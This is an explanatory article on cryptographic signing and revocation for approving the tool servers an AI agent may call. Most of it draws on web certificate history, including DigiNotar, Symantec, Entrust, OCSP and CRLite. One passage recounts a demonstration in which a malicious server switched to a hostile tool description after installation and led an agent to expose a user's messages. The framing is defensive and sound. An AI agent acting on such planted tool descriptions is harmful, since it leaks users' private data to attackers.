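# Key compromise and revocation in signing schemes that control what AI agents may call

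## How a signature comes to decide what an agent may call

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling functions, such as one that searches a mailbox or queries a database. These functions, usually called tools, sit in a separate program, the tool server, which may run on the user's own computer or on another company's machines. The host is the software that runs the agent, connects it to tool servers and passes its calls along. It can also refuse a call. In several schemes from 2025 and 2026, the host lets the agent use a tool server only if someone whose key the host already trusts has signed an approval for that server.

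Under such a scheme, what the agent may call depends on a handful of cryptographic keys, which can leak. Someone then has to notice the leak, revoke the key, and notify every host that still accepts it. Operators of the HTTPS certificate system and software distributors have done this many times. Operators of agent schemes mostly haven't yet, so the older record is the best available guide to how those schemes would fare.

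### One call, from start to finish

Hosts commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to list and call a server's tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version is dated 28 July 2026. MCP's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog in November that they aim to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

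A call begins with the server's address or, for a local server, the command that starts it. Until July, the host and server then opened a session with a handshake. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed the handshake, so every request now carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities. A host may still begin with a `server/discover` request. The server replies with its supported versions, capabilities and identity, which is written by the server's operator and vouched for by nobody else.

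Next the host sends `tools/list` and receives a list of definitions. In the weather example that runs through the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list holds one tool, `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a schema that requires a location. The reply also has a suggested lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so the host can reuse the list for five minutes before it asks again. The host puts these definitions in front of the model, which picks a tool largely on the strength of the name and description. (This is why a hostile description is dangerous. It is text from a stranger, and it goes straight into what the model reads.)

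When the user asks about New York, the model outputs a request for `get_weather` with that location. The host turns the request into a `tools/call` message, and the server runs its function and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy", which the host passes to the model. If the operator later changes the tools, the server should notify any host subscribed to such changes, and the host fetches the list again.

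The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Beyond that, nothing in the sequence requires the host to check whether it should be connected to this server.

### What MCP checks and what it leaves to others

MCP has authorization rules, but they don't answer that question. They are based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account with another. An authorization server issues an access token, a string that the host attaches to each request, and the tool server checks it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes all of this optional and applies it only to servers reached over HTTP. Local servers that communicate through a subprocess pipe should take their credentials from the environment instead.

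The rules are fairly strict for hosts and servers that use them. The host must name the tool server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. The host must also record which authorization server it expects a response from and, if the response names an issuer, compare the two. MCP launched with no authorization framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). It added OAuth in March 2025, a rule tying each token to one server in June 2025, and the issuer check in July 2026.

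These rules determine whether this user's software may use this server. The host also needs to know whether the server may supply tools to this agent. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, doesn't determine that either, because a TLS certificate shows only that the host has reached the domain it asked for, and a malicious domain can have a valid certificate (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*).

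MCP does not verify tool definitions either. A definition has no signature field, and the specification has no step for checking signatures. The closest rule is that hosts must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes about its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the specification leaves hosts to decide which servers to trust. Maloyan and Namiot examined the protocol's first version in *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) and found no message authentication or integrity checks above the transport layer. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, issued in May 2026, also described the protocol as "unaware of message integrity" and advised adopters to add signatures and expiry times to their messages.

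The NSA was writing about the November 2025 version, but the July revision added neither, and the Model Context Protocol project has queued only minor changes since then. One proposal, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), would wrap MCP messages in an outer layer that includes signatures on tool definitions. As of December 2026, though, a host can check a signature before an agent calls a tool only by using a mechanism from outside the core protocol.

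### Keys, signatures and chains

Signing uses two numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. Software signs a message by combining it with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check whether they match. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and if the algorithm is sound, nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key.

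A successful signature check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not whether that person was the owner or a thief.

The verifier still has to establish whose public key it has. On the web it does this with a certificate, a statement that binds a name to a public key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA). A CA normally keeps its most important key, the root, locked away and uses it to certify an intermediate key, which it uses for day-to-day signing. A browser follows this chain from the site's certificate to the intermediate to the root, until it reaches a key in its trust root, the set of public keys it accepts without further proof. A browser maker or an administrator decides which keys go in the trust root, and no signature justifies that choice.

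The agent schemes use this arrangement, often with fewer links. A signer is a key holder whom the trust root allows to vouch for servers. The signer signs an assertion that a named tool server is approved. The host checks the assertion and decides on admission, which is whether the agent may use the server at all. In Metere's design, the host does this against a fixed trust root before the first tool call.

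Certificates also carry an expiry date, and assertions can too. The verifier refuses them after that date. Expiry requires only a working clock, whereas revocation, the withdrawal of an approval before it expires, requires a message to reach the verifier. This proved so troublesome on the web that browsers largely stopped requesting revocation status.

### Where the check can sit

In the weather example, a host could check a signature before it connects, when it receives the tool list, or each time the model requests a call. For a local server, it could also check the program file before running it. Microsoft planned this last check for Windows 11 in *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which made code signing mandatory "to establish provenance and enable revocation". The plan also barred servers from changing their tool definitions while running and sent all traffic through a Windows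 proxy. According to Microsoft's later preview documentation, a server installed without a package identity can appear in the system's agent registry only if the user turns on a setting that reduces protections.

Where the signature is applied matters because it covers only what the signer signed. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a malicious one. The malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, and the agent's software then exposed the user's messages. If a signer had approved the malicious server by name, the approval would have verified both before and after the switch. A signature over the tool definitions would have let the host detect the switch, provided it checked every new list of tools and not just the first.

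A signature shows the host who approved a tool and that the signed content is unaltered, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe. The code behind a remote tool runs where the host can't see it, so an operator can change what the function does without touching the signed description. The signer may also have approved something harmful, out of carelessness or because the harm was well hidden. The tool's safety depends on how well the signer inspected it, and cryptography can't improve that inspection. Metere acknowledges that admission does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within the tools it has, which is one reason the design adds a separate list of permitted tools for each server.

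### What a thief gets

How bad a theft is depends mostly on which key has gone.

Someone who steals a tool server's own key can pose as that server. If it is a TLS key, the thief must also divert the host's traffic, perhaps by tampering with the domain's address records. The approval given to the real server then extends to the impostor, who receives everything the agent sends, including the access token attached to each request, and can send any text back to the model. The harm is serious but limited to that server and its users.

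A thief who has a signer's key can set up their own server and sign an assertion for it, without impersonating anybody. Every host that trusts the signer will admit the new server, within any limits the trust root places on that signer. Servers that the real signer approved keep working as before, so their operators see no sign of the theft.

A stolen root key lets the thief create new signers. It is also the hardest key to revoke, because there is no higher key to sign the revocation with. Someone has to change the trust root on every verifier, usually through a software update, and machines that never update continue to accept the stolen key. Some agent schemes, including Metere's, list signers' keys in the trust root with no chain above them. Replacing a stolen signer key in these schemes requires the same change on every verifier as replacing a stolen root key.

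### How long a stolen key stays useful

The exposure window is the time from a key's theft until the last verifier stops accepting what it signs. It is a sum of delays:

exposure window = detection + decision + propagation + enforcement

Detection lasts from the theft of the key until someone notices. Decision is the time people take to decide to withdraw the key, which can be long when withdrawal will break working services. Propagation is the time notice of the withdrawal takes to reach the verifiers. Enforcement is the delay between a verifier receiving that notice and acting on it. For example, a gateway (an enforcement point that checks an agent's tool calls) may have cached an earlier permission and keep allowing calls until the cache expires.

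For a server's key there is a second limit. If the thief cannot get the approval renewed, the window closes when the approval expires, even if nobody ever notices the theft:

exposure window = the smaller of (detection + decision + propagation + enforcement) and (the approval's remaining lifetime)

Maloyan and Namiot give a sample certificate for a tool server that lasts 365 days, and they propose emergency revocation within four hours, with hosts getting fresh status information every hour. Suppose a thief copies the server's key on day 100 and the operator notices 30 days later. If the decision to revoke takes four hours, propagation takes one hour, and there are no caches, the window is 30 days and five hours. Nearly all of that is detection time, so faster revocation would barely shorten it. If the operator never notices, the window is the 265 days left on the certificate. A one-day certificate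 would keep the window under a day in both cases.

Short-lived approvals make sense for server keys because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. This limit holds only if the thief can't renew the approval. A signer that automatically renews for anyone who can prove possession of the current key would also renew for the thief. An approval with no expiry date sets no such limit.

If the signer's key is stolen, an approval's expiry date no longer caps the window, because the thief can issue new approvals and set their expiry dates. Even if hosts refuse any approval longer than a day, the thief can sign a new one each morning. The only expiry date that still limits the thief is the one on the signer's own key, if it has one, and that is usually much further off. Until then, the window is the sum of the four delays.

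Two of those delays, decision and detection, also grow. The decision gets harder because distrusting the signer, which means removing its key from the trust root, rejects the honest approvals along with the forged ones. Hosts can't tell them apart by signature or date, since the signatures look alike and a thief can backdate forgeries. Revoking only the forgeries would spare the honest servers, but the signer can revoke only approvals it knows about. A thief using a copied key leaves no entry in the signer's records, so unless hosts require every approval to appear in a public log, a forged approval may go undetected until it turns up in use.

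## DigiNotar and the removal of certificate authorities

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA, founded in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries. Browsers and operating systems around the world trusted its root. In the Netherlands it also issued certificates for government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and used it to sign certificates for other people's websites. By late September the company was bankrupt. The case is unusually well documented because the security firm Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 machines and published its findings.

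### From a web server to the signing keys

*Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), dates the first break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder entered through public web servers, at least one of which ran software with a known vulnerability, and then moved into the office network. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling remote-desktop sessions through machines already under control. The intruder began trying to issue certificates the next day and first succeeded on 10 July.

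DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is built never to release the key. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, but some keys stayed active all the time because the CA servers used them to sign revocation lists automatically. Anyone who controlled such a server could have the module sign other things too, so the intruder didn't need to copy a key. A browser can't distinguish certificates signed this way from ones signed with a stolen key. Unlike someone with a stolen key, the intruder can sign nothing new after losing access, but that helped little here because the forged Google certificate was valid for two years.

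Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates, 283 of them issued on 10 July and the rest on 18 and 20 July. The names on them included Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons.

DigiNotar routinely compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but this check had stopped working. When it resumed on 19 July, it found a mismatch. Staff revoked the forged certificates they could identify, found more over the following week, and hired a security firm. By the end of July they believed they had contained the breach, and they did not tell the browser makers about it.

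### The forged Google certificate

One forged certificate that DigiNotar's staff missed covered every Google subdomain. Attackers used it to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran, probably by feeding false addresses to domain name servers. A user who tried to open Gmail reached the attackers' machine instead, and the browser accepted its certificate. The attackers could then collect passwords, login cookies and the contents of mailboxes.

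The scale is known because many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, and the server logged the requests. Between 30 July and 29 August, it returned "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of victims is less certain because people share addresses and some older browsers did not check.

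DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, 16 days before mass interception began on 4 August. If it had warned browser makers that day, they would have had that time to act.

DigiNotar's certificate for Google's domains came to light on 28 August, 49 days after it was issued, when a user posted on a Google forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's domains, and the certificate did not match it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

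### Revoking certificates nobody had listed

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number. DigiNotar's software logged the name on each new certificate but not its serial number, which it stored in a database on the same server. The intruder had deleted records from that database. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recovered 332 of the 531 forgeries, and the Gmail user had posted one more. They had log entries but no serial numbers for the other 198. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

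DigiNotar's status server followed the standard practice of the time and did not report unknown serial numbers as revoked, so forgeries that DigiNotar had no record of passed the check. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed this rule, and the server began to report any serial number missing from the office records as revoked. This blocked even forgeries that nobody had found yet, at least in browsers that checked the server.

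Even the reversed rule could miss a forgery, because the signing software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the key. Such a forgery would match the office records. The logs that could have ruled this out were on the compromised servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights. Fox-IT therefore concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from these CAs, including those dated before the break-in.

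It made one exception, for a CA that served retail payments, because the smartcard for that CA's key had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. An offline record of when staff inserted the other cards might have justified exceptions for other CAs too, but DigiNotar couldn't produce such a record.

### Why browsers removed the root

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for permanently removing the CA. DigiNotar had known about forged certificates for six weeks without notifying Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. The number of forgeries was unknown, and attackers were already using them. Earlier in 2011, after a breach at a reseller of Comodo, another CA, browser makers had blocked the individual certificates but kept trusting Comodo. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had contained and reported the problem immediately.

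Deleting DigiNotar's root from the trust root was not enough. Other CAs had cross-signed some of its keys, issuing certificates for them under their own roots, so browsers could still validate DigiNotar certificates through those roots. Mozilla blocked this on 6 September by marking DigiNotar's root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted (*Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*, 2011). Microsoft did the same for six certificates cross-signed by Entrust and GTE (*More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins*, 2011). A verifier therefore needs a list of keys to refuse as well as a list of keys to accept.

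### What the removal cost the Dutch government

Mozilla's first update spared the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's own root, because the government had said they were safe. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out forgeries there either. That night the interior minister withdrew trust in DigiNotar, and the state took over the running of the company. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, an evaluation by the justice ministry's inspectorate, officials feared that software makers would otherwise distrust every certificate under the state's root, whoever had issued it.

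Microsoft had already removed two DigiNotar roots on 29 August and was now preparing an update to block everything DigiNotar had issued. At the government's request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week, while the rest of the world received it automatically on 6 September (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). Microsoft agreed to the delay reluctantly. The inspectorate records that it worried about falling behind other vendors, and that it pulled out of a joint press release because it didn't want to appear to take security decisions from a government.

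The main difficulty was traffic between computers. A person who sees a browser warning can telephone or come back later, but a server that rejects a certificate stops exchanging data. The minister, quoted in CIO's *Dutch government struggles to deal with DigiNotar hack*, expected organisations to replace website certificates within days and said machine-to-machine certificates would take longer.

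The disruption was limited. The Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter to parliament dated 16 September, reported trouble with online services in a few municipalities and a delay of about six months to new on-board taxi computers. The bar association went back to exchanging paper with the courts. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the government assembled seven specialist teams to help municipalities replace theirs. The interior ministry later put the state's spending on new certificates at €8.7 million, according to Softpedia's *Dutch Interior Ministry Wants $11.3 Million (€8.7 Million) from DigiNotar*.

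The inspectorate judged that the crisis organisation had worked effectively. *DigiNotar* (van der Meulen, 2013) is harsher and counts the lack of an effective mitigation strategy among the weaknesses that let a problem grow into a disaster. These judgements are compatible. The team at the centre of the response was not in any crisis plan, and officials put it together during the first weekend. It did well, but it needed Microsoft to give it an extra week.

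### Who may remove a CA

Mozilla and Microsoft could act because each runs a root programme, through which a browser or operating-system maker decides which CAs its software trusts. Apple and Google run their own. CAs submit to audits and agree to rules, including the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. When a CA breaks a rule, it must publish an incident report, and outsiders can question it in public.

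Those reports make up much of the evidence for removal. A programme doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm. Under Chrome's policy, as Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes it, a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it.

The ability to remove a certificate authority (CA) gives a few companies a lot of power. One reader complained under Mozilla's post that the company was acting as judge, jury and executioner, at the expense of DigiNotar's innocent customers. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That is a fair answer, but it also means that some software may still trust a CA until every root programme has removed it.

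### A public record of what CAs sign

In 2011 neither Mozilla nor Google could list what DigiNotar had signed. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency (CT) in response to such failures, and it provides that list. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a near-final version to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to publish the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and browsers that enforce CT reject public certificates with too few.

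The logs are append-only, and outsiders can verify this. A log's operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log, and signs that hash. To prove that one entry is among *n*, the operator supplies only about log₂ *n* other hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match.

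Domain owners can watch Certificate Transparency (CT) logs for certificates they never requested. If CT had existed in July 2011, the intruder would have had to log the forged Google certificates for CT-enforcing browsers to accept them, and Google could have seen them within about a day. The log entries, stored on machines the intruder didn't control, would also have contained the serial numbers that DigiNotar lost.

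CT does not block misuse by itself. A log accepts any certificate that chains to one of its accepted roots, without checking whether the applicant controls the domain. A forged certificate therefore works as soon as it has its timestamps, and keeps working until somebody notices the log entry and gets a CA or browser maker to act. That may never happen if the domain's owner isn't monitoring the logs.

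### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar and sold certificates under brands including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable certificates Symantec had issued. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), an investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Google had lost confidence in Symantec after several years of such problems.

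Removal was slow. Google's first proposal, as the security training organisation SANS set it out, would have lowered the maximum age of a Symantec certificate with each Chrome release, starting at 33 months in June 2017. After much debate, Google settled on later dates:

- Chrome would stop trusting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists this change under Chrome 65.
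- Chrome 66, due around 17 April 2018, would reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, which Chromium's developers considered the riskiest.
- Chrome 70, due around 23 October 2018, would reject nearly everything else from the old systems.

The last step came 21 months after the first posting. Symantec meanwhile sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA, so its customers could get replacement certificates through the same brands.

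Entrust got gentler treatment. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) recounts that by June 2024 the company had been in trouble with Mozilla and other root programmes over problems going back to 2020. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would drop Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Speaking for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing but added, "We understand what led us here." Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but accept earlier ones until they expired, so site operators could still get a new certificate just before the deadline.

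CT made that cut-off enforceable, because Chrome went by the logs' timestamps, which Entrust could not backdate.

DigiNotar's forged certificates were being used against hundreds of thousands of people, whereas Google's case against Symantec and Entrust rested on poor practice, so waiting was less dangerous with those two. Browsers' harsher treatment of DigiNotar therefore doesn't show that they punish small CAs and spare large ones.

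Microsoft had the same evidence against DigiNotar everywhere, but it delayed its full block only in the Netherlands, where many services depended on the CA. Mozilla also temporarily exempted Dutch government certificates. Removing a CA that serves more sites breaks more pages for the browser maker's users and forces more customers to find replacements at once.

### What an agent trust root needs beforehand

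The signer in an agent scheme is in the same position as DigiNotar. If an intruder takes over its signing machine, the scheme's operators will need to know which tool servers the machine approved and when, and they can't get that from the machine. The scheme therefore needs a record that exists before the breach, is kept where the signer can't edit it, and includes whatever identifier the scheme uses for revocation. Hosts also have to refuse any assertion missing from that record.

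Independent timestamps on that record would let hosts keep accepting approvals logged before the theft and refuse later ones, much as Chrome did with Entrust. This works only if investigators can date the theft. At DigiNotar the intruder issued certificates for nine days before anyone noticed, so a cut-off at the date of discovery would have left hundreds of forged certificates trusted.

Someone must also have the authority to remove a signer. On the web, browser makers decide whether to remove a CA, which is usually a separate company. If one firm runs both the signer and the trust root in an agent scheme, it would have to cut off its own customers based on its own investigation. Agreeing on written grounds for removal before anything goes wrong would make that decision quicker and easier to defend. CA compromises have continued (eMudhra had one in 2026), so the scheme's operators should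 expect to use those grounds.

Agent calls resemble the machine-to-machine traffic that worried the Dutch government. If a host refuses a tool server, a task may halt with nobody there to arrange an alternative. In a letter to parliament, the government suggested building more than one certificate into a system so that its operator could switch easily. A tool server could likewise hold approvals from two independent signers. Hosts that trust both could then drop a compromised signer without waiting for the server's operator to find another.

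## Why browsers stopped asking whether a certificate was revoked

Browser makers seldom remove a whole CA. Far more often, one site's private key leaks and the CA revokes only that site's certificate. Every browser that might encounter the stolen key then has to learn of the revocation. The designers of the web's certificate system expected browsers to check with the CA, but most browsers either never did this properly or have stopped.

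### Lists and status queries

A CA revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL). Each entry also gives the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. The CA signs the whole list and states when the next one is due. The certificate itself doesn't change. As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, the entry in the list is the only record of the revocation, so a browser that never receives the list won't detect the revocation.

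To use a CRL, the browser downloads the list from a web address in the site's certificate, verifies the CA's signature on it and looks for the certificate's serial number. The browser can keep the list until it expires, usually within a day. The drawback is size, because the browser has to download the CA's whole list to check one certificate.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids that download. The browser sends the serial number, plus hashes that identify the issuer, to a server called a responder, which the CA runs. The responder returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with a signature and the times between which the answer holds. (The DigiNotar server that answered "good" for the forged Google certificate was an OCSP responder.)

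*Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) found that the median OCSP answer was valid for a week, and that some were valid for up to 1,251 days. If a browser stores a week-long "good" answer on Monday and the CA revokes the certificate on Tuesday, the browser may keep accepting the certificate until the following Monday. An attacker can also save the last "good" answer and replay it until it expires.

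With both methods, the authority to sign a certificate's status comes from the key that issued the certificate. This isn't a problem when a website loses its own key, but a thief who has the issuing key can forge a certificate and sign a "good" status for it.

### An attacker who can block the query

Suppose a thief has copied a webmail site's private key and controls the wireless network in a café. The site's operator discovers the theft, gets a new certificate and has the CA revoke the old one. When a customer in the café opens the site, the thief diverts the connection to a machine that has the stolen key and presents the old certificate. The browser sends an OCSP query over the same network to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but the thief blocks the query.

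When the browser gets no answer, it can fail closed and refuse the connection, or fail open and accept the certificate as though the CA had answered "good". Nearly all browsers failed open, which in this case sends the customer's password to the thief. At home, the customer's query would have reached the CA, but the connection would also have reached the real site, so the answer would have made no difference.

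Chrome engineer Adam Langley compared revocation checks that fail open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in his ImperialViolet post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). A later survey, *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019), also treats failing open as effectively the same as not checking.

Not every attacker blocks the status query. The attackers who intercepted Google traffic in Iran let users' queries through to DigiNotar, so a prompt revocation would have protected many of those users, at least until the attackers noticed and began blocking queries. Langley responded to such cases by arguing that an attacker who can divert a site's traffic can usually block the status query. An attacker close to the site's own server may not be able to, but can probably get new certificates from other CAs.

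### Whether to refuse when no answer comes

Browser makers had decent reasons for failing open. Many hotel and airport networks block all other traffic until the visitor signs in on a login page, called a captive portal. If that page uses HTTPS, the browser can't reach the CA to check whether the page's certificate has been revoked. A browser that failed closed would refuse to load the page, and the visitor couldn't get online.

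CAs also have outages. Chung and colleagues sent 14,634 queries every hour to 536 responders, from six places around the world, between April and September 2018. They found that 36.8% of responders had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. During one two-hour failure at Comodo, the researchers' machines in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul couldn't get a status for about 163,000 of the million most popular sites. If every browser had failed closed and had no stored responses, users in those regions couldn't have reached those sites. Some of the risk has since moved to the content delivery networks that CAs use to distribute their responses. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) reports that one of them, Akamai, served 62% of all revocation responses.

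Langley also complained about delay and privacy. A successful OCSP query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, while the user waited for the page. It also revealed to the CA which site a user at a given IP address was visiting. Content networks later cut the delay, and Chung and colleagues cite a median of 20 milliseconds in 2016. The privacy problem remained, and anyone along the route could also read the queries because browsers usually sent them unencrypted. Both complaints are objections to sending the query at all, so only captive portals and outages bear on what a browser should do when it gets no answer.

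Liu, Tome and colleagues made the best-known argument for failing closed in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). They thought that refusing the connection would alert users to the danger and push CAs to run reliable services. They also noted that content networks can copy revocation data widely, so a CA's own server needn't be a single point of failure. The outage figures partly support them, because an outage of a few hours does little harm to anyone who already holds a revocation response valid for a week.

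But a browser visiting a site for the first time has no earlier revocation response to rely on. Browser makers also had an incentive not to fail closed. As Liu and colleagues acknowledged, a user whose browser fails closed sees a page that won't load, while a less careful browser opens it. Any browser maker that adopted the rule alone would therefore appear to have the worse product.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

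With OCSP stapling, the website's server, instead of the browser, fetches a signed OCSP answer about the site's certificate. The server keeps the answer and sends it to each browser along with the certificate. The browser verifies the CA's signature on the answer, so the site can't alter it. This removes the extra delay, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting.

Stapling alone doesn't help in the café, because the thief's machine can omit the answer and a browser that fails open accepts the certificate anyway. Must-Staple, a standard from 2015, fixed this with a flag inside the certificate that requires browsers to reject the certificate unless it comes with a valid answer. The thief can't remove the flag without breaking the CA's signature. At most, the thief can replay the last "good" answer until it expires, typically within a week.

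Stapling spread slowly, and few certificates used Must-Staple. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were hosted solely on servers that supported stapling. Chung and colleagues reported that by 2018 roughly 35% of the most popular sites with OCSP certificates stapled a response, but only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates had the Must-Staple flag.

Of the browsers tested, only Firefox, on desktop computers and Android, enforced the Must-Staple flag. The two leading web servers of the time, Nginx and Apache, handled stapling badly. Nginx sent its first visitor no stapled answer. Apache made the first visitor wait, kept sending answers after they had expired, and threw away a valid answer if the responder returned an error. A site operator who turned on Must-Staple therefore risked locking out Firefox users without better protecting Chrome users.

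In *Feature request*, a thread on a Chromium mailing list, a developer defended leaving the Must-Staple flag out of Chrome and said user metrics showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". In a statement, the Internet Architecture Board noted the further difficulty that a site with the flag depends on its certificate authority to supply revocation answers whenever they are needed.

Chung and colleagues thought a few large CAs, browser makers and server developers could fix most of this, but they didn't. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 sample. It announced it would reject requests for the flag from 7 May 2025, and said very few of its subscribers had been requesting it.

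### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, sometimes including its private key, without leaving a trace. When the bug became public in April 2014, operators couldn't tell whether anyone had copied their keys, so the safe course was to replace the keys and revoke the old certificates. No other event has tested mass revocation on the web so thoroughly.

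Liu and colleagues collected about 5.1 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the whole IPv4 address space, made between October 2013 and March 2015. From October 2014, they also downloaded 2,800 certificate revocation lists (CRLs) every day to see which certificates the certificate authorities had revoked. Just over 1% of unexpired certificates were revoked before Heartbleed, and more than 8% were by the end of the study, mostly because of the bug.

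Even so, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so a month after the Heartbleed announcement, according to an earlier measurement cited by Liu and colleagues. Researchers at Northeastern University observed that revocation takes hours or days because it needs people to act. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for other companies, estimated that the Heartbleed revocations also added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

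The browsers did worse than the operators. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 configurations that varied the chain length, revocation method and type of failure. No browser in its default settings both checked every certificate and rejected those whose status it couldn't get. Internet Explorer came closest. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation, and those on Android accepted a certificate even when the site stapled a "revoked" response.

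CRLs could also be inconveniently large. Half the lists were under 900 bytes, but most certificates pointed to larger ones. The median certificate's list was 51 kB, and the largest list was 76 MB. A phone that opened several sites could have had to download more revocation data than page content.

### Lists sent out by the browser maker

In a 2012 post, Langley proposed that Google collect revocations centrally and send them to Chrome through its existing update system. The browser could then check a certificate against a list it already had, without a query that would add delay or that an attacker could block. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas defeating an OCSP check only requires blocking it during the attack.

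Chrome's lists, called CRLSets, left out most revocations. Liu and colleagues found that they contained 41,105 of 11.5 million revoked certificates, or 0.35%. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent CRLSets were about 600 kB and held 35,000 of four million revocations, just under 1%.

Google leaves out so many revocations because it considers most of them administrative, for instance when a customer changes supplier. On that view, a low percentage isn't alarming as long as the dangerous ones are included. In 2024 Chrome added certificates that CAs had revoked for key compromise, and a message on its developers' mailing list said that Chrome should block these within 24 to 48 hours. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous revocations. About half of all revocations give no reason, and some owners may leave it out to avoid admitting a break-in. This objection was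 much weaker when sending the full list took a lot of bandwidth, but now that it takes little, Mozilla has the better argument.

Chromium still describes CRLSets as mainly a way to block certificates in emergencies. By default, Chrome doesn't generally send OCSP queries or download CRLs from CAs, and how Google picks CRLSet entries isn't public.

Mozilla took a similar approach to CA certificates. Mozilla's *Security/Features/Browser CRL* described a list, pushed to browsers, that could block a root, intermediate or website certificate without a new version of Firefox. The resulting list, OneCRL, covers intermediates. There are far fewer intermediates than website certificates, so one short list can hold every revoked one. In 2015 it had eight entries. Browser makers used their block lists again in 2026, after the key compromise at eMudhra.

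### How CRLite fits every revocation into a few megabytes

CRLite is Mozilla's system for sending Firefox every revocation on the web. The raw CRLs come to about 300 MB, too much to send each user every day. Mozilla compresses them using CT logs, which list nearly all existing certificates.

The method, which Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, describes in full, uses two filters. The first flags every revoked certificate and also, by mistake, a small share of the good ones. Mozilla has the complete list, so it can run every certificate through this filter and find the mistakes. The second filter stores one bit for each flagged certificate to show whether it is really revoked. If *r* of *n* certificates are revoked and the first filter wrongly flags one good certificate in 2^*k*, the two filters together need roughly

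size in bits = *rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*) / 2^*k*

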